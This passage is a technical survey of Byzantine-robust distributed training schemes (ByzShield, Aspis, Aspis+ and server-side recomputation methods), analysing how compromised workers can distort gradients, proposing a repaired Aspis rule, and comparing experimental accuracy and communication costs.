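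For majority voting, we can show with a short argument of our own that the general problem is NP-hard if workers may have unequal loads. Given any network in which every point has three links, we create one worker for each point and one extra worker. Each link becomes a file computed by the workers at its two ends and by the extra worker. An attacker with q workers, where q is more than 2, can distort 3(q − 1) files only if it controls the extra worker and the workers for q − 1 points that have no links among them. Deciding whether a network contains such a set of points is a classic NP-hard problem.

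This result does not apply to ByzShield, where all loads are equal and the assignment is very regular. Nobody appears to have proved that finding the worst set is hard for Latin squares. Such a proof would offer little protection anyway, because an attacker might still quickly find a set that is nearly as bad, and many clusters are small enough to search exhaustively. ByzShield's security has to come from its bounds, which hold even if the attacker knows the worst set.

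### Experiments on CIFAR-10

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using Amazon's cloud. Their main tests had 25 workers, of which 3, 5 or 9 were Byzantine, and five copies of each file. For each scheme, they chose the Byzantine workers that maximised the distortion fraction, which makes these tests stricter than those in the DRACO and DETOX papers, where the attackers were random. Each batch had 750 images, or 30 per file, so each worker computed gradients for 150 images per step under ByzShield and DETOX, against 30 in the baseline. To make the comparison fair, they tuned the learning rate separately for each method in trial runs of 200 steps.

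ByzShield used the coordinate-wise median after the vote in all these tests. Its clearest advantage was under ALIE. Besides its average lead of at least 20% over the plain median and DETOX, it clearly outperformed Bulyan and Multi-Krum. When three Byzantine workers sent constant vectors, ByzShield was about 20% more accurate than methods based on signSGD, but its lead was smaller with five. A smaller set of tests with 15 workers, two of them Byzantine, showed similar effects under ALIE.

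The methods differed less when attackers reversed their gradients. With few attackers, every method worked well. With nine, DETOX failed and Multi-Krum without redundancy beat ByzShield. Bulyan could not be used because it needed 39 gradients and only 25 were available. Multi-Krum needs only 21 gradients to tolerate nine false ones, so the server could have applied it after ByzShield's vote. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy suggest that such combinations might do better than the median, but they did not test them.

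ByzShield improved accuracy but made training considerably slower. With three attackers using ALIE, a full training run took 3.14 hours with the plain median, 4 hours with DETOX and 10.81 hours with ByzShield. Each step took about 13, 17 and 45 seconds, respectively.

Redundant computation explains little of the difference, because DETOX workers process as many images as ByzShield workers do. Communication is a more likely cause. A DETOX worker sends only one vector, since its whole group has the same files. In ByzShield no two workers have the same five files, so each worker has to send a vector for every file to let the server vote on each file separately. The server receives 125 vectors per step instead of 25, which is about 5.5 gigabytes instead of 1.1 for a model with 11 million four-byte parameters. The server also has to take the median of 25 vectors, whereas DETOX leaves it with five.

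Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy expect that graphics processors and more efficient communication could reduce this overhead, but the amount of communication still rises steeply with cluster size. In the Latin-square assignment, each of the K workers sends K/r vectors, so the server receives K²/r. A cluster of 303 workers with three copies of each file would send about 30,600 vectors at every step, each as long as the whole model, and would need a batch of at least 10,201 samples to put one in each file.

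## Aspis: finding the attackers by comparing every pair of workers

A vote on one file uses only the answers for that file. But workers share many files, so a worker that lies leaves a record of disagreements with other workers. Aspis, the scheme of Konstantinidis and colleagues, uses this record to look for attackers before it combines any gradients. As a result, attackers can distort fewer files than under any scheme that makes the same number of copies and relies on voting alone. The published rule has a gap that lets two attackers take control of the update, but a small change closes it.

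### One file for every set of workers

Aspis creates one file for every possible set of r workers out of K, which makes C(K, r) files. With seven workers and three copies of each file, there are C(7, 3) = 35 files. Each worker computes 15 of them, and every pair of workers shares five.

When the answers arrive, the server draws a graph with one point for each worker. It links two workers only if their answers match on every file they share. A clique is a set of workers who are all linked to each other. Honest workers always give matching answers, so they form a clique of at least K − q workers.

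The server then looks for the largest clique in the graph, and what it does next depends on whether there is a tie:

- If one clique is larger than all the others, the server treats its members as honest and expels everyone else. For each file, it takes the answer of any remaining worker, and it drops the file if no such worker has it. It then averages the gradients.
- If several cliques tie for the largest, detection has failed. The server takes a majority vote on each file and applies the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median to the winning gradients.

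The server repeats the whole procedure at every step and keeps no record of earlier steps, so an attacker gains nothing by changing which workers it controls.

Rounding errors matter more here than in an ordinary vote, because one mismatch between two honest workers removes their link and breaks up the honest clique. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy ensured that honest copies were identical in their implementation. If copies differ slightly, the server needs a tolerance when it draws the links, as well as grouping nearly equal answers before the vote.

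### Careless attackers among seven workers

Suppose workers 1, 2 and 3 are Byzantine and falsify every file they compute. Each disagrees with all four honest workers, so no clique can contain both an attacker and an honest worker. Workers 4 to 7 form a clique of four, while the attackers could form a clique of at most three, even if their false answers matched. The server finds the honest clique and expels all three attackers.

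Of the 35 files, 34 have at least one honest copy, and the server recovers their true gradients. Only the attackers have the file for the set {1, 2, 3}, so the server drops it.

The same happens in any cluster where fewer than half the workers are Byzantine. Attackers alone hold C(q, r) files, which is 4 of 455 when four of the 15 workers are attackers. Konstantinidis and colleagues count these files as distorted, but under their rule no false gradient reaches the average, so the actual effect is a slightly smaller batch.

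### Attackers who contradict only some honest workers

Attackers who know the rule can avoid detection by lying only when certain honest workers are watching. In the same cluster, they choose workers 4, 5 and 6 as targets and never contradict worker 7. They return a matching false gradient on a file only if they hold the majority and worker 7 does not have it:

| Workers who compute the file | Number of files | Accepted gradient |
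|---|---|---|
| Attackers 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | False |
| Two attackers and one of workers 4, 5 and 6 | 9 | False |
| Two attackers and worker 7 | 3 | True |
| At most one attacker | 22 | True |

The graph now has two largest cliques, {1, 2, 3, 7} and {4, 5, 6, 7}. Workers 1, 2 and 3 contradict workers 4, 5 and 6, and worker 7 agrees with everyone. The server cannot determine which clique is honest, so it takes a vote on each file and accepts 10 false gradients out of 35.

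Detection has still reduced the damage. With voting alone, the attackers could also have lied about the three files they share with worker 7, raising the total to 13.

### Deriving the stated maximum

An attacker can contradict at most q workers without exposing itself. If it contradicts more, it has fewer than K − q − 1 links and cannot belong to a clique of K − q workers, so the server can identify it as Byzantine. Konstantinidis and colleagues use this limit to bound the number of distorted files.

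Suppose the attackers win the vote on a file with j matching false answers, where j is at least r' = (r + 1)/2. There are at most C(q, j) ways to choose these attackers. The other r − j workers on the file gave a different answer, so each of the j attackers contradicts all of them. They must therefore come from a set of at most q workers, which leaves at most C(q, r − j) choices. Adding up the possibilities gives

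C(q, r')·C(q, r − r') + … + C(q, r)·C(q, 0) = ½ · C(2q, r).

The sum has a simple interpretation if all the attackers contradict the same q honest workers. Together, the two groups contain 2q workers, and C(2q, r) files are assigned only to these workers. Since r is odd, either the attackers or the honest workers have a majority on each of these files. The two groups are equal in size, so the attackers have the majority on exactly half of the files.

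The attack reaches the bound. It leaves two cliques of K − q workers, one containing all the honest workers and the other containing the attackers and the honest workers they never contradict. In the seven-worker example, the formula gives ½ · C(6, 3) = 10.

### What the assignment gains and what detection adds

With 15 workers and three copies of each file, Aspis has 455 files. It differs from ByzShield in how it assigns files to workers and in detecting attackers, and the effect of each change can be measured separately. The assignment treats all sets of q workers alike, so it reaches the lowest fraction of corrupted files that any assignment can achieve with voting alone. Detection then reduces the fraction further.

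| Attackers (q) | Distorted files, voting alone | Fraction | Distorted files, stated maximum with detection | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 0.029 | 2 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 37 | 0.081 | 10 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.154 | 28 | 0.062 |
| 5 | 110 | 0.242 | 60 | 0.132 |
| 6 | 155 | 0.341 | 110 | 0.242 |
| 7 | 203 | 0.446 | 182 | 0.400 |

With four attackers, ByzShield has a worst-case fraction of 0.20. The assignment lowers this to 0.154, and detection lowers it to 0.062, so detection accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. With voting alone, each of the six pairs of attackers can outvote any of the 11 honest workers, so the attackers win 66 files, plus the 4 files held by three attackers. Detection limits each pair to four honest opponents, which reduces the 66 files to 24 and leaves the other 4 unchanged.

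Detection helps less as the number of attackers grows, because the attackers can contradict more honest workers. Seven attackers can contradict seven of the eight honest workers, so detection prevents only 21 of 203 distortions.

The stated maximum for Aspis is below the baseline fraction q/K whenever fewer than half the workers are attackers, which is not true of ByzShield's worst case. Aspis helps most when there are few attackers. In a large cluster with three copies of each file and a tenth of the workers Byzantine, the stated maximum is about 0.4% of the files, compared with at least 2.8% for voting alone. With 21 workers and four attackers, Konstantinidis and colleagues report fractions of 0.021 for Aspis, 0.10 for ByzShield and 0.286 for DETOX.

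### An attack that exceeds the stated maximum

Konstantinidis and colleagues present ½ · C(2q, r) as the maximum number of files that attackers can corrupt with any strategy. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy had claimed in their first paper on Aspis that no other attack could corrupt more files. The claim does not hold for the algorithm as printed. The counterexamples below are unpublished but can be checked by hand.

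If four of 15 workers are Byzantine and they contradict only three honest workers instead of four, the other eight honest workers agree with everyone. The attackers and these eight form a clique of 12, while the honest workers form one of 11. The clique with the attackers is now the single largest, so the server trusts it and expels the three honest workers whom the attackers contradicted.

This also makes each false gradient more effective. After an expulsion, the server skips the vote and takes each file's gradient from any remaining worker that holds it. If a file is held by one attacker and two expelled workers, the attacker's false gradient is the only one left, although it would have lost a vote two to one. The attackers can therefore falsify every file held only by themselves and the three expelled workers, as long as at least one attacker holds it. C(7, 3) = 35 files are held only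 by these seven workers. One of them is held only by the expelled workers, so the server drops it. The other 34 are falsified, six more than the stated maximum of 28.

In general, this attack distorts C(2q − 1, r) − C(q − 1, r) files. For 15 workers and three copies, the results are as follows:

| Attackers (q) | Honest workers contradicted | Stated maximum | Distorted under the printed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
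| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 28 | 34 |
| 5 | 4 | 60 | 80 |
| 6 | 5 | 110 | 155 |
| 7 | 6 | 182 | 266 |

With six attackers, the total is the same as under voting alone, so detection adds no protection. With seven, the attackers distort 0.58 of all files, compared with 0.45 under voting alone and 0.47 in the baseline.

No attack that leaves a single largest clique can distort more files than this. A clique larger than the honest one must have at least K − q + 1 members. At most q of them are attackers, so at least K − 2q + 1 are honest. The attackers in the clique must return correct results for every file that any of these honest workers has. They can therefore falsify only files held solely by the remaining workers, of whom there are at most 2q − 1.

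After an expulsion, the server averages the gradients instead of taking their median, so attackers can do more harm with fewer false gradients. Suppose there are only two attackers. They return the same false gradient for the one file that they share with a certain honest worker, and return the true gradients for all other files. The largest clique contains every worker except that honest one, so the server expels the honest worker and averages 455 gradients, one of which is false. That one false gradient is enough for the attackers to make the update anything they like. The attack that reaches the stated maximum would distort two files, but the median would limit their effect.

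The proof has a gap because it counts only files on which the attackers have a majority. This is correct when the server votes, but not when it expels workers. In the attack with four Byzantine workers, each contradicts only three others, so none exceeds the limit on contradictions.

The printed rule for ties also has a gap. The proof relies on the server removing any worker that contradicts more than q others, and the text notes that the server can do this at once. But neither printed algorithm includes this step, and the vote after a tie uses all r answers. Four attackers can exploit this by making one of them a decoy. The decoy contradicts one honest worker and agrees with the other ten, which creates a second clique of 11 and forces a tie. The other three attackers can then lie on every file without losing their votes. They win the 37 files assigned to at least two of them. The decoy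 helps them win three more, each assigned to the decoy, one of the other attackers and the honest worker the decoy contradicts, for a total of 40.

Because of these attacks, the stated maximum is not guaranteed to hold for the algorithm as printed. The attacks do not invalidate the published experiments, which used careless attackers or attackers who contradict exactly q honest workers.

### A rule that restores the bound

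The server can close both gaps by expelling only those workers that it knows to be Byzantine. All honest workers belong to a clique of at least K − q workers, so a worker that belongs to no clique of that size must be Byzantine. The repaired procedure has three steps:

1. The server finds all cliques of at least K − q workers and expels only workers that belong to none of them.
2. For each file, it accepts a gradient only if at least r' of the remaining workers returned it. Otherwise, it drops the file.
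3. It takes the median of the accepted gradients. If exactly K − q workers remain, all of them must be honest, so it can instead use any of their answers and average.

The bound of ½ · C(2q, r) now holds for every strategy. If the server accepts a false gradient, at least one attacker who returned it is still in the cluster. This attacker belongs to a clique of at least K − q workers, so it disagrees with at most q others. Those q include every worker that returned a different gradient for the file, so the original count of possibilities still applies.

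The attackers also cannot make the server drop much of the batch. Honest workers never lose their votes, so the server can drop a file only if at least r' attackers have it. With four attackers among 15 workers, it can drop at most 70 of the 455 files.

The attack on three honest workers now distorts 22 files instead of 34. Every worker belongs to a clique of at least 11, so the server expels nobody, and the attackers distort only the files on which they have a majority. The attack with a decoy distorts nothing, because the server expels the other three attackers. The two attackers who controlled the average still distort one file, but it is now one of 455 values in a median. The repair needs little extra work, since the published method already lists all cliques that cannot be enlarged. But the server must know q or an upper limit on it, and the printed detection algorithm uses neither.

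### Aspis+: fewer files and a longer memory

Aspis needs a very large batch to fill its files, which can hinder training. Konstantinidis and colleagues therefore designed a variant, Aspis+, to defend against weaker attackers. It uses far fewer files and makes up for the lost comparisons by collecting evidence over several steps.

Aspis+ assigns files with a block design, in which every pair of workers shares the same number of files. The arrangement of 35 files for 15 workers in the previous section is one example. Seven workers need only seven files if each pair shares one:

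{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 7}, {1, 5, 6}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 7}, {3, 4, 5}, {3, 6, 7}.

With 25 workers there are 100 files, and each worker returns 12 gradients.

With so few files, the server can learn little from a single step about who is lying. It therefore reshuffles the workers at every step and keeps the same graph for a fixed number of steps, called a window. At the start of each window, the server links every pair of workers, and it removes a link when two workers disagree. Once a worker has disagreed with more than q others, the server flags it and ignores its answers until the window ends. If the server has flagged more than q workers, it keeps the flags only on the q it flagged most recently. For files with both flagged and unflagged workers, it uses the answer of an unflagged one. Unlike Aspis, this method still applies a robust rule to the gradients after finding attackers.

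In an example with seven workers, workers 1 and 2 are Byzantine and falsify the one file they share at each step. In the first step they share it with worker 3, in the second with worker 7 and in the third with worker 5. By then each has disagreed with three honest workers, which exceeds the limit of q = 2, so the server flags both.

Without the reshuffling, the two attackers would contradict only worker 3, and the server would never find them. With 15 workers and two attackers, the third worker on their file is equally likely to be any of the 13 honest ones. They need about 3.3 steps on average to contradict three different workers. This fits the experiments, in which the server found all attackers within five steps.

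The design assumes the intermediate attacker described at the start, which controls a random set of workers for a number of steps and lies whenever they have a majority. Konstantinidis and colleagues do not analyse the worst case for Aspis+. Two further calculations, also unpublished, suggest that a cleverer attacker could evade it or turn it against honest workers.

An attacker who knows when each window begins can limit how often it sends false results to avoid detection. Two attackers among 15 workers can contradict two honest workers in each window without the server flagging them, and can do so again whenever the reshuffling puts them with either of those two. In a window of 15 steps, this lets them distort one file in 35 at about four steps.

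An attacker that can switch which workers it controls at every step can get honest workers flagged. Suppose q is 2 and the attacker wants to remove a particular honest worker. In the first step it controls two workers that share a file with the target, and in the next step it controls two others that do. After both pairs have returned false results, the target has disagreed with four workers, so the server flags it. Each of the four has disagreed with only one other worker and keeps its vote.

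### Linear regression

Konstantinidis and colleagues adapted a convergence theorem by Chen, Su and Xu to Aspis. It covers strongly convex problems in which the server uses all n samples at every step and combines the files with the geometric median. The distance to the best parameters then shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches the order of

√(df/n),

where d is the number of parameters. The error grows with the number of files, f, because each file then contains fewer samples. With 455 files, this term is about 9.5 times as large as with the five files of DETOX, although Aspis can tolerate more attackers. The theorem also relies on the stated maximum for distorted files, and it assumes that the server always uses the geometric median, whereas the printed algorithm averages after an expulsion. The repaired rule satisfies the theorem's bound on distorted files if the server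 keeps the geometric median throughout.

The experiments used a regression problem with 50,000 samples and 100 parameters, with 15 workers and three copies. When two or four attackers reversed their gradients, all methods reached a similar loss. The redundant schemes were faster than the geometric median without redundancy, which needed at least 100 steps. With six attackers, Aspis converged within 30 steps, while DETOX diverged in all 100 simulations. DETOX also failed in every run when six attackers sent a constant vector. Its failures are expected from the vote counts, since six well-chosen attackers control three of DETOX's five groups.

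Another test compared Aspis with Aspis+. The Byzantine workers were a random set that changed every 50 steps, and Aspis+ used a window of 15 steps. Attackers facing Aspis falsified all their files, while those facing Aspis+ falsified only the files on which they had a majority. Aspis+ converged faster, but both methods ended with a loss of about 10⁻²⁰ or less.

### Image classification on CIFAR-10

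The experiments on CIFAR-10 trained ResNet-18 for 16 passes over the data. Under ALIE, Aspis clearly outperformed the plain median, DETOX, and both Bulyan and Multi-Krum run without redundancy. Repeating these tests with a second random seed barely changed the accuracy of Aspis but noticeably changed that of the other methods.

The batch sizes complicate the comparison. In the tests with 15 workers and ALIE, Konstantinidis and colleagues used batches of 14,560 images for Aspis but 480 for DETOX and the methods without redundancy. They kept the number of passes over the training data the same, so Aspis updated the model about 55 times during training and the other methods about 1,670 times. The attacker therefore had far fewer chances to shift the model under Aspis, though each update could also be larger because the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

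The difference in batch size also explains why Aspis did so well with four attackers. The earlier calculation gave every scheme the same batch, and it predicted almost no advantage in that case because the small files of Aspis have noisy gradients. In this experiment, each Aspis file had 32 images, as many as each file in the baseline. When the files are equally noisy, four attackers can move the median less than a fifth as far under Aspis as in the baseline. Because Aspis had a very large batch, the experiment doesn't show how well it would do with the batch its competitors used.

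A test with 21 workers was harder on Aspis because each file had only three images, while each baseline worker had 32. The results under ALIE were similar to those with 15 workers, which suggests that the advantage of Aspis does not depend entirely on large files. However, its batch still had 3,990 images, about six times as many as the batches of the other methods.

Reversed gradients did less harm. Most methods reached about 80% accuracy, but DETOX failed with four attackers, who distorted 40% of its gradients. When attackers behaved carelessly and Aspis could identify them, Aspis improved on DETOX mainly under the ALIE attack.

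The tests of Aspis+ used random attackers and much smaller batches, with 770 images for 15 workers. Against two attackers using ALIE, Aspis+ was at least 15% more accurate than the other methods. With 25 workers, seven of which sent constant vectors, it beat methods based on signSGD by at least 20%, and its lead was larger with nine attackers. None of the attackers in these tests limited how often they lied or tried to get honest workers flagged.

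### The cost of so many files

With 15 workers and three copies, each Aspis worker computes a fifth of the batch, the same share as in DETOX or ByzShield. But it returns 91 gradients per step, while a DETOX worker returns one and a ByzShield worker five. The server therefore receives 1,365 gradients per step, or about 60 gigabytes for a model with 11 million four-byte parameters.

A larger batch spreads this communication over more images, but it also means fewer updates per pass over the data. With 32 images per file, Aspis sends three times as many vectors per pass as the baseline, because it makes three copies of each file. With three images per file, as in most of the tests with other attacks, it sends about 32 times as many as a baseline with 32 images per worker.

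Konstantinidis and colleagues found that Aspis took up to five times as long as other schemes to complete the same number of passes. They ran many of the experiments by simulating the server and all the workers on one machine, so the slowdown could be greater on a real network.

The search for cliques adds almost no time. Finding the largest clique is NP-complete in general, but a test with 100 workers and five copies took at most 15 milliseconds. That test examined only the graph, however. An Aspis assignment of that size would have about 75 million files, and each worker would have to return 3.8 million gradients at every step. Even 25 workers with five copies would need 53,130 files, more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

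Konstantinidis and colleagues recommend Aspis for large data sets and fairly compact models, since the server must hold all the gradients in memory. In that setting, Aspis needs only the workers' answers to find careless attackers and restrict careful ones. But when two cliques tie, the server can't identify the honest workers by comparing the same answers further. It could do so by computing a disputed gradient itself.

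## Recomputing disputed gradients at the server

When workers return different gradients for the same file, the server can compute the true gradient itself instead of taking a majority vote. It compares the result with what the workers returned and identifies the workers that sent false gradients, even if they outnumber the honest ones. Exact recovery then needs only q + 1 copies of each file, rather than DRACO's 2q + 1, whichever q workers the attacker controls.

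### Why q + 1 copies are enough

At least one of any q + 1 workers is honest, so if all q + 1 return the same gradient, it is correct. If their answers differ, the server computes the gradient itself and excludes every worker whose answer was wrong, so it never excludes an honest worker.

DRACO's lower bound no longer applies, because it assumes that the server has only the workers' answers. Each file now needs at least q + 1 copies, unless the server always computes that file's gradient itself. With only q copies, the attacker may control every worker that holds one and have them all return the same false gradient, so the server would see no disagreement.

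If the server recomputed disputed gradients itself, two attackers among 15 workers in DETOX's groups of three could no longer distort any gradient. However, each file in this cluster is a fifth of the batch, which is all that a worker computes in a step. If the server were no faster than a worker, recomputing one whole file would roughly double the length of the step, so the main problem is to keep the server's share of the work small.

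### Checking at random steps

Gupta and Vaidya (2019), in *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning*, proposed giving a sample to extra workers only after a disagreement. Their deterministic scheme first gives every sample to q + 1 workers. If their gradients for a sample differ, the server gives it to q more workers and takes a majority vote among all 2q + 1 gradients. The server then excludes the workers that the vote shows to have sent wrong gradients for the rest of training. In a variant called self-checks, the server computes the disputed gradient itself, so one computation replaces the q additional ones.

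Every dispute removes at least one attacker, so disputes can occur at no more than q steps. At all other steps, the workers compute q + 1 gradients for each one that the server uses. Gupta and Vaidya call this twice as efficient as DRACO, which is nearly true for large q, but with one attacker it is only 1.5 times as efficient. A deterministic scheme needs at least q + 1 copies at every step to guarantee exact recovery.

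Workers need not send each gradient separately. In an example with three workers, one of them Byzantine, each worker computes two of three gradients and sends one combination:

- Worker 1 sends g₁ + 2g₂.
- Worker 2 sends −g₂ + g₃.
- Worker 3 sends −g₁ − 2g₃.

The server can compute the sum g₁ + g₂ + g₃ from any two messages. If the gradients are 1, 2 and 3, the messages are 5, 1 and −7, and every pair gives 6. If worker 3 sends −5 instead, the three pairs give 6, 4 and 5. This disagreement shows that a worker sent a false message but not which worker, so the server has to order further computations to find out.

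The second scheme saves much more work because it duplicates no computation at most steps. The workers first return their gradients as in the baseline. Before updating the model, the server decides with probability p to check these gradients. If it does, it has other workers recompute them from the same samples. Attackers therefore have to return their gradients before they know whether the server will check them.

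Gupta and Vaidya give a lower bound of 1 − 2qp/(2q + 1) on the expected efficiency. With two attackers (q = 2) and checks at a tenth of the steps (p = 0.1), this is 92%. But the formula averages the efficiency of individual steps, which gives too little weight to steps that need more computation. If every check required five copies, the workers would compute 1.4 gradients for each one used, an overall efficiency of 71%. If no check finds a fault, each requires only three copies, and the overall efficiency is 83%.

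The drawback is that some false gradients reach the model. A worker has probability p of being caught each time it sends a false gradient, however rarely it does so. On average, it therefore spoils (1 − p)/p updates before the server removes it, or nine if p is 0.1. Two attackers can spoil an average of 18 updates by taking turns, but only nine if they always send false gradients at the same steps.

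Gupta and Vaidya argue that a limited number of false updates does no lasting harm, because training converges from any starting point. This is a reasonable assumption for convex problems, but one enormous false gradient could destroy everything a neural network has learned. Their definition of exact fault tolerance also covers only the limit of infinitely long training. In a real run, attackers could behave honestly until the final step and then have a 1 − p chance of ruining the model. The server could prevent this by always checking the last steps.

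An adaptive version makes late attacks easier because p falls with the loss. At each step the server chooses p by weighing the efficiency lost to checks against the chance of a false update, giving the second a weight of 1 − e^(−L), where L is the current loss. If two attackers lie at every step, p is 0.93 at a loss of 2.3, typical of an untrained classifier with ten classes, but only 0.14 at a loss of 0.1. The method also requires the server to know how often attackers lie.

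Both schemes assume that the attacker controls the same workers throughout training. After each exclusion, the server lowers its estimate of how many of the attacker's workers remain. An attacker that can move to other machines could let the server exclude q workers, after which the server would assume that none were left and stop making copies. If the server excluded no workers and kept q fixed, the deterministic scheme would still recover every gradient, as long as the attacker could not switch workers between the first answers and the vote. Random checks would offer little protection, because the attacker could spoil every unchecked step.

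### Narrowing a dispute to one sample

A file is a sum over many samples, and the server can find out where two workers' sums diverge before it computes anything. *Trading Communication for Computation in Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding* introduced this method, and Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations*, developed it further. They use fixed groups, as DETOX does, but with at least q + 1 workers in each. Every worker sends the sum of its gradients, and if the sums in a group differ, the server proceeds as follows:

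1. It picks two workers whose sums differ, and one coordinate in which they differ.
2. It asks the first worker for that coordinate's sum over the first half of the samples, and asks the second whether it agrees.
3. If the second worker disagrees, the server continues with the first half. If it agrees, the two must disagree about the second half, because their totals differ, and the server continues there.
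4. When only one sample is left, the server computes its gradient and excludes any worker it has shown to be wrong.
5. It repeats the procedure until all remaining sums match.

An attacker cannot avoid detection by changing its answers during the search. Each reply about one half of the samples also fixes the attacker's claim about the other half, so the search always ends at a sample on which the two workers differ. Each search removes at least one attacker, so the server computes at most q single-sample gradients per step for the whole cluster.

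The searches add almost no communication. In Hofmeister and colleagues' example, 10 of 11 workers are Byzantine, and every worker computes gradients for the same 10,000 samples. The model has a million parameters, each stored in 16 bits. Finding one sample among 10,000 takes 14 halvings, and each requires one 16-bit number from one of the two disputing workers and one bit from the other. Ten searches add at most about 2,400 bits, while one full gradient takes 16 million. DRACO would need 21 workers to tolerate the same attackers, so the total sent to the server is 48% lower than with DRACO. In the earlier paper, both workers sent numbers, which took almost twice as many bits per halving.

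Hofmeister and colleagues also prove that the server needs some communication to compute as few gradients as possible. In this example their lower bound is about 111 bits, roughly a twentieth of what the method may use. The gap matters little because the gradients themselves are much larger.

The number of exchanges matters more than their size. The ten searches could take up to 290 sequential rounds of messages. At a millisecond per round, this adds about 0.3 seconds to a step, but over slow connections the exchanges could take longer than the computation.

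The searches also depend on exact arithmetic. With ordinary floating-point numbers, an honest worker's two halves may not add up to exactly the total it sent, because rounding depends on the order of addition. Hofmeister and colleagues avoid this problem by treating gradients as values from a finite set. In practice, workers could round gradients to whole-number multiples of a small unit before adding them.

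The guarantee covers a single step and uses no record of earlier ones, so the attacker may control different workers at every step. But it must not change them during a step. If it switched to another worker halfway through the searches, more than q workers could lie in the same step, and a group might have no worker that answered honestly throughout.

### A dispute with two attackers and three copies

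Suppose that three workers compute the same eight samples and that workers 1 and 2 are Byzantine. In one coordinate the true gradients are 2, 3, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6 and 4, which add up to 27. Worker 1 claims 12 instead of 2 for sample 6, and worker 2 claims 14 instead of 4 for sample 3. Both send a total of 37, which would win a majority vote. For simplicity, both workers in each search send numbers here:

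| What the server asks for | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight samples | 37 | 37 | 27 |
| Samples 1 to 4 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Samples 5 and 6 | 17 | not asked | 7 |
| Sample 5 | 5 | not asked | 5 |
| Samples 1 and 2 | not asked | 5 | 5 |
| Sample 3 | not asked | 14 | 4 |

The server first compares workers 1 and 3. They agree on samples 1 to 4, so they differ on the second half, and two more questions narrow the disagreement to sample 6. The server computes the gradient of sample 6, gets 2 and excludes worker 1. It then compares workers 2 and 3, who differ on the first half, and narrows their disagreement to sample 3. It computes that gradient, gets 4 and excludes worker 2. The server accepts worker 3's total of 27 after 14 answers, compared with 24 if every worker had reported every sample.

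The attackers could have played differently, but no choice would let the false total through:

| Attackers' move | Server's computations | Attackers exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the same false value for the same sample and defend it | 1 | 2 |
| Each falsifies a different sample | 2 | 2 |
| Only one lies | 1 | 1 |
| One sends the true total but lies when questioned, to protect the other | 2 | 2 |

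In the last case, the server may compare the two attackers first. The one with the true total can then give a false answer that leads the search to a sample on which the other is right. The server excludes the attacker that gave the false answer, but it still has to compare the one with the false total against worker 3.

At most, the server computes two gradients in addition to the 24 that the workers compute. DRACO would need five copies, or 40 gradients.

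Two server computations are also the minimum that guarantees a correct result. After the first computation exposes worker 1, workers 2 and 3 still disagree about sample 3, and either could be the second attacker. Hofmeister and colleagues generalise this attack to show that any scheme with fixed groups of q + 1 workers may need q computations.

Attackers lose little by being exposed, because the server lets excluded workers return at the next step. If the attackers always controlled the same workers, the server could keep those workers excluded and would need at most two computations in the whole of training. If the attackers can change workers, permanent exclusion would gradually remove honest machines, so the server should let excluded workers return. The attackers could then force two computations at every step.

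### Extra copies and other assignments

Adding copies beyond q + 1 reduces the server's work. Suppose each group has q + u workers, so at least u are honest. The server can then reject any answer that fewer than u workers support. To force a computation, at least u attackers must give the same false answer, and the computation exposes all of them. The server therefore needs at most q/u computations, rounded down, which Hofmeister and colleagues prove is the minimum for fixed groups.

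With two attackers and four copies, for example, if the attackers send different false answers, each answer has only one vote, and the server rejects both without computing anything. If they send the same false answer, they tie with the two honest workers, and the server identifies both attackers by computing the gradient once.

An attacker could try to avoid this by agreeing with its partners at first and then disagreeing with them during the search. The server therefore asks every worker in both camps to accept or reject the final claim about the single sample. If fewer than u workers take one side, the server excludes them without a computation. Attackers can prolong the searches this way, but they then force fewer computations. The extra copies can also compensate for slow workers. If up to v workers fail to answer, with v below u, the maximum becomes q/(u − v), rounded down.

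*Interactive Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding for General Data Assignments* (Jain, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to any assignment that gives every sample the same number of copies. This is harder because two workers may have no common set of samples whose sums the server can compare. As in DRACO's cyclic code, each worker sends a weighted combination of its gradients, and the server can calculate the full sum from any K − q − u + 1 honest messages. The server forms q + 1 overlapping groups of this size and compares their results. If all the results match, they are correct. Jain and colleagues prove that with only q groups, attackers could make every group give the same false sum.

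Their example has three workers, one of them Byzantine, and three samples, each assigned to two workers. Worker 1 sends g₁/2 + g₂, worker 2 sends g₂ − g₃, and worker 3 sends g₁/2 + g₃. The full gradient sum, g₁ + g₂ + g₃, equals worker 1's message plus worker 3's, and also worker 2's message plus twice worker 3's.

If the gradients for samples 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 4 and 6, worker 3 should send 7 but sends 10, so the two groups' totals are 15 and 18 instead of 12. The server then asks for the parts of the messages that concern samples 1 and 2. Worker 3 again adds 3, and the totals are 9 and 12. Both groups give 4 for sample 2 alone, so their values for sample 1 are 5 and 8. Only worker 3 has sample 1 in the second group, so the 8 must come from worker 3. The server computes the true gradient for sample 1, which is 2, and so exposes worker 3.

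This method needs up to q + 1 − u server computations. Jain and colleagues leave open whether extra copies could reduce that number as much as they do in fixed groups. The method also sends more messages than fixed groups do, because whole groups answer each question. With 15 workers, two attackers, three copies and a batch of 750 samples, the searches may require sending 280 numbers, while fixed groups send at most 16 numbers and a few dozen bits.

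In *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations*, Rajesh, Karamchandani and Prabhakaran (2025) showed that a suitable assignment of tasks to workers can reduce the server's work. They consider tasks of any kind and recover each result, not only the sum. In their first protocol, the workers return all their results before the server computes anything.

The server saves computation by comparing disputes about different files. Suppose q is 3 and every file has four copies. Workers 1 to 4 compute file A, and workers 2 to 5 compute file B. Worker 1 disagrees with the other three about A, and worker 2 disagrees with the other three about B. If worker 2 were honest, workers 3, 4 and 5 would be the three attackers, so worker 1 would be honest too. But two honest workers cannot disagree, and workers 1 and 2 disagree about A. The server can therefore establish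 that worker 2 lied without computing anything. That leaves only two other attackers, so the three matching answers for B must be correct. The server then has to compute only A itself.
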